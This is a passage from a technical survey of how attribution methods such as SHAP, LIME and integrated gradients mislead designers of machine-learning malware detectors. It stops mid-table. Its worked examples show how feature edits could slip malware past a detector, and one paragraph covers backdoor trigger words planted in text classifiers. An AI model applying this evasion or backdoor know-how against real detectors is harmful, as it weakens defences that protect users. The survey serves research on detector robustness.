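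Even an explanation that meets stricter standards can omit the route an attacker would take. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, call an explanation sufficient if the selected part of a program alone gets the same verdict, and necessary if removing that part changes the verdict. In the example, the call and the permission together pass both tests, since an app with only these two features scores 1.3 and the original app without them scores −0.3. This explanation still omits the attacker's route. Higgins and colleagues distinguish such factual explanations from counterfactual ones, which identify a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction.

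For a linear detector, the plain gradient is enough to find that change, because each feature's weight is exactly how much adding it changes the score. For a neural network, the gradient is only a rough guide. Adding a permission moves a feature from 0 to 1, and the slope at the starting point may not hold over that distance. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero for every feature, including those that would sharply lower the score if added. Finding changes that get an app past such a detector requires trying combinations and scoring the results.

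## Mathematical limits on what feature attributions show

SHAP adds features one at a time, so it needs scores for inputs with some features missing, and the analyst must choose how to fill in the missing values. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, argue that the attributions depend on this choice and the data used to make it, and do not necessarily describe how malware behaves.

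The detectors in this study examine Windows program files without running them. Their features describe byte frequencies, entropy (how random the bytes look), readable strings, headers, imported functions and other parts of the file. These features are linked because they come from the same file. For example, malware authors often pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting its code so that it is restored only when the program runs. Packing changes the byte frequencies, entropy and strings together.

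### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Interventional SHAP keeps the known features of a file and takes the missing ones from other files, whether or not they fit together. Conditional SHAP takes them only from files that match the known features. If S is the set of known features, x the file and X a random file from the data, the two scores are:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

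Conditional and interventional averages agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they used interventional averages as an approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two in an abstract example, restated here for Android apps. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if an app contains the call that sends text messages and 0 otherwise, and ignores the permission to send them. Half of all apps have both features and half have neither, so the average output is 0.5. For an app with both, the output is 1, and SHAP has to divide the remaining 0.5 between the two features.

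Under interventional SHAP, adding the permission first doesn't change the expected output, because the call still varies across all apps. The call therefore gets 0.5 and the permission gets 0. Under conditional SHAP, the permission implies the call, so adding either feature first raises the expected output to 1. Each feature gets 0.25, although the detector doesn't use the permission.

Interventional SHAP gives the right answer here, but it does so by scoring apps that have the call without the permission, and no such app exists in the data. A real detector's scores for such combinations may be arbitrary because it was never trained on them. Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever two groups of features carry information about each other, mixing them from different files produces a different distribution from that of real files. They conclude that interventional SHAP queries the detector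 on files that no real program would match. However, their proof shows only that some combinations become more or less common, not that they are impossible, and it gives no estimate of how much the attributions change.

### How unused features get credit

Conditional SHAP has a different problem when features are redundant. Suppose m features each identify the same hidden factor exactly, such as which tool packed the file, and the detector uses only one of them. The detector outputs 0.9 for one file and 0.3 on average, so SHAP has to explain a difference of 0.6.

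Whichever of the m features comes first reveals the factor, and the expected score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9. The others then add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the possible orders, so each receives:

φ = (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / m

With m = 3 there are six orders, and each feature comes first in two of them. Each feature therefore gets 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2, even though the detector uses only one of the three. If the designers add seven more measurements of the same factor, each feature's share drops to 0.06, although the detector and its verdicts stay the same. Interventional SHAP would give the feature the detector uses the full 0.6 in both cases.

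The redundancy doesn't have to be exact. Mohseni and colleagues consider a detector that uses a feature B and ignores a feature R, and derive the conditional credit for R:

φ_R = ½ (E[f(X) | R = r] − E[f(X)])

The factor of ½ appears because R comes before B in half of the orders. In the other half, B has already fixed the output, so R contributes nothing. R gets credit whenever its value helps to predict the output.

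This credit can also change sign from one collection of files to another, even when the detector and the file being explained stay the same. Suppose B is entropy and R, which the detector ignores, is a string that a certain installer tool leaves in files. Suppose also that the average score is 0.3 in each of two collections. In the first, malware authors favour the tool, so files with the string average 0.7 and the string gets +0.2. In the second, most of the tool's users are legitimate companies, so files with the string average 0.1 and the string gets −0.1.

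### Experiments on Windows malware

Mohseni and colleagues trained six malware detectors, using LightGBM and XGBoost on each of three public datasets, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. Both programs build a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. All six detectors were accurate. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. It also gives the share of SHAP credit that the original features lost after the researchers added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018.

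| Measurement | LightGBM | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC on EMBER-2018 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| AUC on EMBER-2024 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| AUC on BODMAS | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Mean loss of credit to copies | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Median loss of credit to copies | 44.3% | 28.9% |

Before adding copies, they measured how strongly the feature groups depend on each other. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte frequencies, strings and entropy were correlated with each other and, more weakly, with sections and headers. The correlations were stronger in BODMAS.

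For EMBER-2024 they used another measure, interaction information, which is positive when two groups of features predict the output better together than their separate contributions would suggest. It reached about 0.20 bits among headers, imports, digital signatures and the tables that locate parts of the file. Their proof about mixtures requires a different kind of dependence. Two features can be independent and still predict the label only in combination, as they would if a file were malicious whenever exactly one of two coin flips came up heads.

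The results came closest to the theory with the LightGBM detector and 20 pairs of features, each an original and one copy. The total credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% that the formula predicts for m = 2. The copies received 2.262. As the number of copies rose to 100, the loss settled between 40% and 50%. Results with XGBoost were erratic. Some feature groups lost over 80% of their credit, while others briefly gained some. Mohseni and colleagues report that predictive performance did not change.

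They describe the detectors as fixed and conclude that only the explanation changed. But they attribute the pattern to how the trees select among identical features at each split, which happens during training. If they retrained the detectors with the copies included, the new detectors may have used the copies, and crediting the copies would be correct. The experiment would then show that equally accurate detectors can rely on different features, not that the explanation of a fixed detector can change.

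The paper also doesn't state which version of SHAP for trees it used. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a popular version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, can rank features differently for two decision trees that compute exactly the same function. That algorithm estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional SHAP values. Because the paper may have used this algorithm, the 49.5% figure is weak confirmation of the redundancy formula, although the formula follows from the definition of conditional SHAP and needs no experiment.

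### Describing the model or describing the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is the correct version, because an attribution should describe how the output changes when someone changes the model's inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose and give an example in favor of each version.

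In the first, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the definition, since in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is how much the score falls when that feature is set to its average.

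In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, and hid those genes among 1,000. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also credited genes the model had dropped.

A designer who wants to know what a detector relies on is asking the first kind of question, so interventional SHAP is the better choice. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that impossible inputs may not matter much when the goal is to reproduce a model's decision boundary. The unrealistic mixtures may even be an advantage, because attackers build unusual files on purpose and the designer needs to know how the detector behaves on them. But SHAP averages over all the mixtures, including many that no attacker could turn into a working program.

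### How a feature can matter and get no credit

Averaging can also hide a feature that the detector does use. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero at every point where data exist. An invented detector with two features shows how an attacker could benefit from something similar. It flags files that score 0.6 or more:

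| | No certificate block | Certificate block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packed | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Not packed | 0 | 0.3 |

Half of the files in the data are malicious, are packed and have no certificate block. The other half are harmless, are not packed and have a certificate block. The average score is 0.55.

Suppose SHAP adds the missing certificate first for a malicious file. The packing feature still varies across both kinds of file, so the expected score is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4, a fall of 0.15. If SHAP adds packing first, the expected score is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65, and the missing certificate then raises it by 0.15 to 0.8. The two changes cancel out, so the certificate gets zero credit. The same happens for the harmless files.

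A designer who looked at every file in the data would therefore see an attribution of zero for the certificate each time and might ignore it. An attacker who adds a certificate block to the malware lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.5 and gets past the detector.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. In the example, shuffling makes all four combinations equally common and raises the certificate's average absolute credit from 0 to 0.075. They prove that a feature's SHAP values are then zero at every combination that shuffling can produce if and only if the function doesn't depend on that feature across those combinations.

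Their guarantee for small but nonzero values is much weaker. If a model with d features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute credit on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/d². For Drebin's 545,000 features, ε must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹². The bound also limits only the average error over files, so it doesn't rule out a large error on the single file an attacker needs to evade detection.

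### The impossibility theorems

Mohseni and colleagues show how SHAP can mislead when features depend on each other. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result that holds even if the features are independent. It applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data.
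- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but left it to future work.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

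Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a score rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Let the sensitivity and specificity of the analyst's test be its worst-case chances of giving the right answer for rising and for falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip is right half the time in each case, so it already reaches 1. The same limit applies to determining whether the model responds to a feature at all.

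The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. For example, a detector might use one feature, the share of a file that is compressed, and flag files that score 0.6 or more. The baseline share is 0 and the file's share is 0.8. Three such detectors could all score 0.1 at the baseline and 0.7 at the file, so by completeness the attribution is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for each.

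| Detector | Score as the compressed share rises | Score at a share of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rises steadily from 0.1 | 0.85 |
| B | Rises to 0.9 at a share of 0.6, then falls | 0.5 |
| C | Rises to 0.7 at a share of 0.5, then stays flat | 0.7 |

Compressing the rest of the file lets it evade detector B, makes it more suspicious under A and has no effect on C. In all three cases, the attribution of 0.6 correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't show which edit would evade the detector.

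The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models in the class, but attributions may still work well for the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of them about security. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

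How far the theorem applies to security depends on the detector. It doesn't cover linear models like Drebin, where both questions can be answered exactly from the weights. It also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but features that are only present or absent have just two. The theorem as written doesn't cover boosted trees either, because their scores change in steps. It best fits neural networks that use features such as byte frequencies or entropy.

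### Questions that direct queries can answer

Some narrower questions have reliable answers. The gradient shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. Suppose an analyst wants to detect whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and finds such an effect with a probability of at least

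1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests of a single feature give a probability of 92%. For ten features that may interact, reaching a probability of over 90% takes about 20,000 tests, because the number of tests required grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee does not hold for boosted trees, whose scores can jump within an arbitrarily small interval.

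When features are only present or absent, an analyst can try every combination. To check whether any selection from ten harmless-looking permissions would get a certain app past the detector, the analyst scores all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. This settles the question for those ten permissions in feature space, but not for other edits.

### What follows for hardening

A designer might use SHAP to find the features a detector relies on most, delete the ones that attackers can easily change, and retrain. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the detector never used, in which case deleting it changes nothing. Interventional SHAP avoids this error, but other features may carry the same information as the deleted one. In the example with three measurements of the same packing tool, deleting the one in use leaves two others, and the retrained detector can use either to give the same scores as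 before. Whether evasion has become harder depends on how easily attackers can change the replacement.

A feature ranking from one trained detector is also an unreliable guide to the retrained version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. This is because equally good models can differ in which of the correlated features they rely on more. Averaging attributions over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features then tie.

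One response is to credit correlated features as a group, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. If SHAP treats the three packing measurements as one feature, the group gets the full 0.6, and the designer can see that deleting one measurement is not enough.

SHAP can still be useful despite these limits. Mohseni and colleagues themselves would keep it as a "constrained diagnostic" if analysts state the data distribution and check the results against knowledge of malware. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

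Stating the distribution can make a large practical difference. In the five-feature Android detector, SHAP assigned 0.54 to the missing graphics library, which understated the effect of adding it. A designer who knows that the detector is linear and that 60% of the background apps have the library can recover the true effect by dividing 0.54 by (0 − 0.6), which gives the library's weight of −0.9.

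## Controlled tests of explanations on security models

The theorems show that an explanation can mislead, but not how well explanation methods work on the detectors people build. Warnecke and colleagues tested six methods on four neural networks. Three were white-box methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and ε-LRP) and three were black-box methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA). Later studies have adopted many of their evaluation criteria.

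| Network | Task | Input | Data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Drebin's features | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 features, converted to 0 or 1 | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's raw instructions, sometimes over 500,000 | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Security flaws in C and C++ code | 50 tokens of source code | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

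Drebin+ replaces Drebin's single layer of weights with a network that has two hidden layers of 200 units. VulDeePecker is designed to find programmers' mistakes, not malware.

Warnecke and colleagues first checked whether the choice of method matters. If Tᵢ is the set of k features that method i ranks highest, the overlap between two methods is

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

The comparison used each explanation method's top 10 features, or top 50 for DAMD. The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every method produced a different top ten.

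*Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the study, shows three explanations of one snippet from the VulDeePecker data. The snippet fills a 100-character buffer and then copies it into a buffer with room for 50. LRP and LIME highlight the copying command, where the overflow happens, and mark the filling command as evidence against a flaw. Integrated gradients marks the filling command as evidence for a flaw. A programmer would prefer the explanation from LRP and LIME, but the network may have flagged the snippet for a bad reason, in which case that explanation would be unfaithful. Choosing between the explanations therefore requires a measurement that doesn't depend on how sensible they look.

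### The six criteria

Descriptive accuracy measures what happens to the score when someone deletes the features an explanation ranks highest. For an input x of class c,

DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

where x₁ to xₖ are the top k features. If the explanation found the features that matter, the score falls quickly. In the five-feature Android detector, deleting the text-message call and then the permission takes the score from 1.5 to 0.5 to −0.3. An explanation that put the internet permission first would lower it only to 1.3 at the first step. Warnecke and colleagues plotted the score against k and reported the area under the curve, so lower is better.

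Sparsity matters because an analyst can read only a short list. They scaled the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram h of them, and calculated the "mass around zero":

MAZ(r) = ∫ h(s) ds, from −r to r

Sparsity can be measured by plotting the share of features whose attribution lies within r of zero as r increases. A large area under this curve means that the explanation marks most features as irrelevant. For one malicious app in the DAMD data, LRP assigned a relevance above 0.2 to 14 instructions, and LEMNA did so for 2,048. A sparse explanation can still be wrong, because the few features it singles out may have no effect on the prediction.

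The other four criteria concern use in a security system:

- Completeness means that the method returns a usable explanation for every input. (For integrated gradients, the same word meant that the attributions add up to the change in score.)
- Stability means that repeated runs on the same input and network give the same top features.
- Efficiency means that the method is fast enough not to hold up an analyst.
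- Robustness means that an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the verdict. Warnecke and colleagues judged this from published attacks, without running their own, and rated all six methods weak.

### What the measurements showed

The table averages each method's results over the four networks.

| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
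| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| ε-LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 176 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for anyone without access to the network. The results differed greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. On Drebin+, plain gradients (0.472) did as well as LRP (0.474) and nearly as well as integrated gradients (0.446). On DAMD, gradients scored 0.858 and the other two about 0.50. On VulDeePecker, LIME was marginally the best of all at 0.571, so access to the parameters is not always an advantage. LEMNA, the only one of the six methods designed for security, came fifth.

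The stability results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to repair a detector. Two runs of SHAP on the same Drebin+ app shared on average 2.6 of their top ten features, and two runs of LIME shared 4.8. A designer who planned repairs around SHAP's ten features would get a mostly different list by running it again. On DAMD, no sampling method reached an overlap above 0.04. This is unsurprising for LIME and LEMNA, because they fitted their models to 500 altered copies, far too few to determine a weight for each of several hundred thousand instructions.

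Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP don't sample at random, so they give the same explanation every time they are run on the same input. This perfect stability is no evidence that the explanations are right. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture. Its outlines would be perfectly stable as explanations of an image classifier, even though the program never uses the classifier.

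LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also failed on many harmless apps. They work by deleting features, which soon makes malware look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. If every altered copy gets the same verdict, the methods have no difference to learn from, and for one harmless app SHAP returned zero for every feature. Warnecke and colleagues counted an app as explainable if at least 5% of its copies got the opposite verdict, a share they found is sometimes enough. On Drebin+, 97.1% of the malicious apps met this condition but only about 31% of the harmless ones. (Their appendix also gives 24.2%, but 31% fits their total of 66.3% unexplainable apps.) On DAMD, fewer than 6% of the harmless apps met it.

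This gap directly affects hardening. A designer could learn from harmless apps what attackers can add to malware to disguise it, but the methods that depend on deletion are least usable on those apps.

### Is deletion a fair test?

Descriptive accuracy can mislead because deleting many features may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the features mattered. Warnecke credits this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who propose deleting the top features from the data, retraining the model and ranking explanations by how much accuracy the retrained model loses. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also warns that deletion measures have severe limitations as tests of faithfulness.

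How much this matters depends on the input. Any Android app lacks nearly all of Drebin's features, so removing a few more does not make it very unusual, though an app that kept the text-message call but lost the permission for it would be odd. In VulDeePecker, the test replaces words of source code with vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any code. The Drebin+ scores are therefore more trustworthy than the VulDeePecker scores, which also differed least between methods.

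Retraining doesn't make the test reliable either. In the earlier example of three measurements of the same packing tool, removing the one the detector uses and retraining it causes no loss of accuracy. An explanation that correctly named that measurement would then fail the test.

Deletion also favours methods that compare the input with an empty one. With ordinary apps as its background, SHAP ranked the missing graphics library third in the five-feature example. Deleting an absent feature changes nothing, so this ranking would lower SHAP's score even though it is correct for a comparison with ordinary apps. This probably doesn't account for SHAP's poor result here, because Warnecke and colleagues describe their version as setting features to zero. SHAP's instability is a likelier cause.

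Finally, attackers mostly add features, and a deletion test doesn't measure whether an explanation can predict the effect of an addition.

### Has the ranking held?

Later researchers have reused the criteria more consistently than they have reproduced the results. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes E-XAI, a framework that applies the same six criteria to three network-intrusion datasets. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses mass around zero, stability and running time to compare explanations on five security datasets.

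The lead of integrated gradients over LIME has held up on neural networks. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, tested nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found that methods working backward through the network identified relevant features better than those that alter the input. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, in *Poster*, a 2024 summary of that work, give scores for a detector trained on the Mimicus PDF data. One of their measures is faithfulness, which is commonly calculated as a correlation. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives the formula:

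μ = corr( Σ gᵢ over i in B, f(x) − f(x_B) )

Here B is a random set of features, gᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and x_B is the input with the features in B reset to a baseline. The result is 1 if the attributions of a set always rise and fall in step with its effect on the score. This is still a deletion test, but it resets many random sets of features instead of only the top features.

Integrated gradients scored 0.777 for faithfulness, gradient times input 0.668, LIME 0.217 and the plain gradient 0.105. The plain gradient's low score contradicts the earlier study, in which it did almost as well as integrated gradients on Mimicus+ (0.213 against 0.206). The encoding of the features may explain the difference. Warnecke and colleagues encoded features as 0 or 1, and for a feature with the value 1, the gradient equals gradient times input. If a feature is a byte position in the thousands,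 the two can differ by a factor of thousands.

Integrated gradients also ranked features differently on the two PDF detectors. In the earlier study, two counts of JavaScript elements topped its list for malicious files. In the later study, its top ten included neither count and began with three features describing the position of images, although plain gradients and LIME did list the JavaScript counts. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed a malware specialist with ten years of experience, who asked whether the model or the explanation method was responsible for such inconsistencies. That question cannot be settled from these scores, because nobody knew in advance what the detector relied on.

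The ranking of LIME and SHAP is less settled. Fan and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. They used five collections of Android malware, 10,000 harmless apps and 295 features, and mainly explained random forests of 100 trees. The average agreement between the methods was below 0.3. For one malicious app, the permission to read text messages supported the classifier's verdict according to LIME but weighed against it according to SHAP.

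In one of what they call sanity checks, Fan and colleagues changed the values of each explanation's top features and recorded how often the verdict changed. LIME did best. Changing its top five features changed the verdict for 71% of the malware in one collection. Another check tested whether apps from the same malware family get similar explanations and apps from different families get different ones. With the top five features and 36 families, LIME's lists overlapped by 0.84 within a family and 0.23 between families. The figures for SHAP were 0.45 and 0.10, and for LEMNA 0.18 and 0.04. The study included no gradient-based methods, so it doesn't contradict the finding that integrated gradients beats LIME.

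*Extending XReason* (2025) found SHAP more stable than LIME on network-intrusion data, reversing the earlier ranking. When each method was run twice on the same inputs, SHAP always returned identical values and rankings, while LIME never did. The version of SHAP could explain this, since exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP involve no random sampling, whereas Kernel SHAP does. A claim that SHAP is unstable therefore needs to specify the algorithm and the model.

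*Extending XReason* also compared both methods with formal explanations, which use logical reasoning about the model to find a minimal set of features that guarantees the verdict. The average rank correlation with formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is harsh on both methods because a formal explanation has only two ranks, in the set or outside it, so a method that ranks every feature separately cannot match it perfectly. There may also be several minimal sets. If a detector flags any app that has the text-message call or the permission, either one alone is a complete formal explanation, while SHAP splits the credit between them. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) avoids the problem of multiple sets by computing all the minimal explanations for each input.

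### What changes when a model is retrained

Designers retrain detectors constantly, including for most repairs. Go and Lee (2018), in *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, used a visual explanation method on image-style neural networks for security tasks. They found that a model retrained with the same data, settings and procedure could give the same answers while focusing on significantly different parts of many inputs. Test accuracy would not reveal this change.

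Warnecke and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model-stealing experiment. They used the verdicts of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ to train imitations with one, two or three hidden layers, then explained the originals and the imitations with LRP. The top ten features of an imitation overlapped with those of the original by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. LRP is deterministic, so the three or four features in ten that differ reflect differences between the networks rather than noise in the method. Warnecke and colleagues were testing whether an outsider could explain a copy instead of the original, and they considered this better than using LIME or SHAP.

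Fan and colleagues found much less change in random forests. They trained forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, and another four that differed only in their random seed. The lists from LIME and SHAP overlapped by around 0.85 between forests, while LEMNA's overlapped by less than 0.4. Averaging over a hundred trees probably makes forests more alike than separately trained networks are.

Oddly, though, LIME's explanations overlapped more across different forests than across repeated runs on a single network, where the overlap never exceeded 0.48. The formula doesn't explain the difference, because the two overlap measures are identical for lists of equal length. Neither does the number of features, which was 295 for the forests and only 135 for Mimicus+. The remaining possible explanations are the type of model and the number of altered copies, but neither study varied them in a way that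 would separate their effects.

### Planting a fault

Another kind of test starts with a model whose fault is known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the model a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training picture of one class.

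A model may not use a planted signal, so they checked whether it did. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the class it marked. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class. Mohseni and colleagues' planted test, which added exact copies to their malware data, did not include this check.

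Adebayo and colleagues then used a visual similarity score to compare heat maps from faulty and sound models. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, and guided backpropagation is a gradient variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

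| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model, picture with tag: similarity to a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, picture with tag: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound model, picture without tag: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

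The heat maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it, only somewhat less clearly, when it doesn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. All the methods had difficulty with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

The bottom row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and examines only pictures without it. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same maps for both models, so they don't reveal the fault. The other maps differ more, but an analyst usually has only one model, and two sound models trained separately may also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and concludes that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is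 unknown.

TCAV, which tests for a concept that the analyst supplies, detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms. It detected the blur less reliably. It revealed a fault only when the researchers tested for the planted signal itself, because scores for ordinary medical concepts were similar in faulty and sound models.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for faulty models was 4. When participants had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 with each of three explanation methods: SmoothGrad, TCAV and one that shows the most influential training pictures. After a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

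These results come from images and may not carry over to malware. Two differences favour the security designer. A shortcut in a malware collection is usually present in the held-out files too, so the designer doesn't have to detect it from files that lack it. And a list of named features is easier to search than a heat map, where a blur has no clear outline. The designer still has to recognise which features are shortcuts, possibly among hundreds of candidates.

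### Planted faults in security data

Few researchers have run controlled tests of explanations on security models. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) tests integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT on three network-intrusion datasets. It adapts an attack on explanations, using a biased feature that the explanation should expose and an unrelated column that could take its place. Over 100 runs, the unrelated column misled the explanations less on NSL-KDD than on the other two datasets, but the explanations also exposed the biased feature less often.

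*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tests explanations on text classifiers with planted trigger words. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. On film reviews, Shapley values recovered 49% of the trigger words responsible for wrong answers, and the paper's own method recovered 89%. The classifier was an ensemble, which combines a group of predictions by vote, but the researchers computed the Shapley values on the single underlying model because using the full ensemble took too much computation. Part of the gap therefore comes from this shortcut.

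*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) is the closest match to a malware designer's problem. The study deliberately trained a neural network on a set of Windows programs in which every harmless one was unpacked and every malicious one was packed. The network could therefore separate the classes by signs of packing without learning anything about what makes a program malicious. The study then applied TRUSTEE, which builds a surrogate decision tree, and repeated the experiment five times.

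The most important feature in every run was the four-character string "QQSV". In the first run, it occurred in 3,018 of the unpacked harmless files and 339 of the packed malicious ones. The researchers could not tell what the string was from its name alone, so they inspected the surrounding bytes and found that it typically belongs to the certificate details in the digital signature at the end of a file. They attribute its rarity in packed malware to compression.

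The explanation thus led the researchers to the imbalance they had planted, but they already knew that they had separated packed from unpacked files. A designer without that knowledge would have had to work out why four meaningless letters mattered. The surrogate tree also only imitates the network, so its top feature needs checking on the network itself. To do the equivalent of Adebayo and colleagues' check, the researchers could append the string to packed malware and count how many files the network then passes. This would test both the explanation and a way to evade the network.

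## Audits that used explanations to find faults in published detectors

Auditors of a published detector have no planted fault to check against, so they have to judge from the explanations which features look wrong. That judgement can be mistaken because the detector depends on a feature less than the explanation suggests, or because the feature looks odd but is a real sign of malice. Auditors can test the first possibility by changing the feature and rerunning the detector, but not all of them do.

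### Explanations without a follow-up test

After comparing the explanation methods, Warnecke and colleagues used the explanations to examine their four networks. For malicious files, integrated gradients ranked two JavaScript counts as the PDF detector's most important features, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript. The researchers were still dissatisfied, because an attacker might evade the detector by removing or disguising the JavaScript. Other high-scoring features, such as the number of trailers (a trailer tells PDF software where to find the file's contents), had no apparent link to security, and the researchers considered them artefacts of the data.

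| Feature | Counts towards | Share of harmless files | Share of malicious files |
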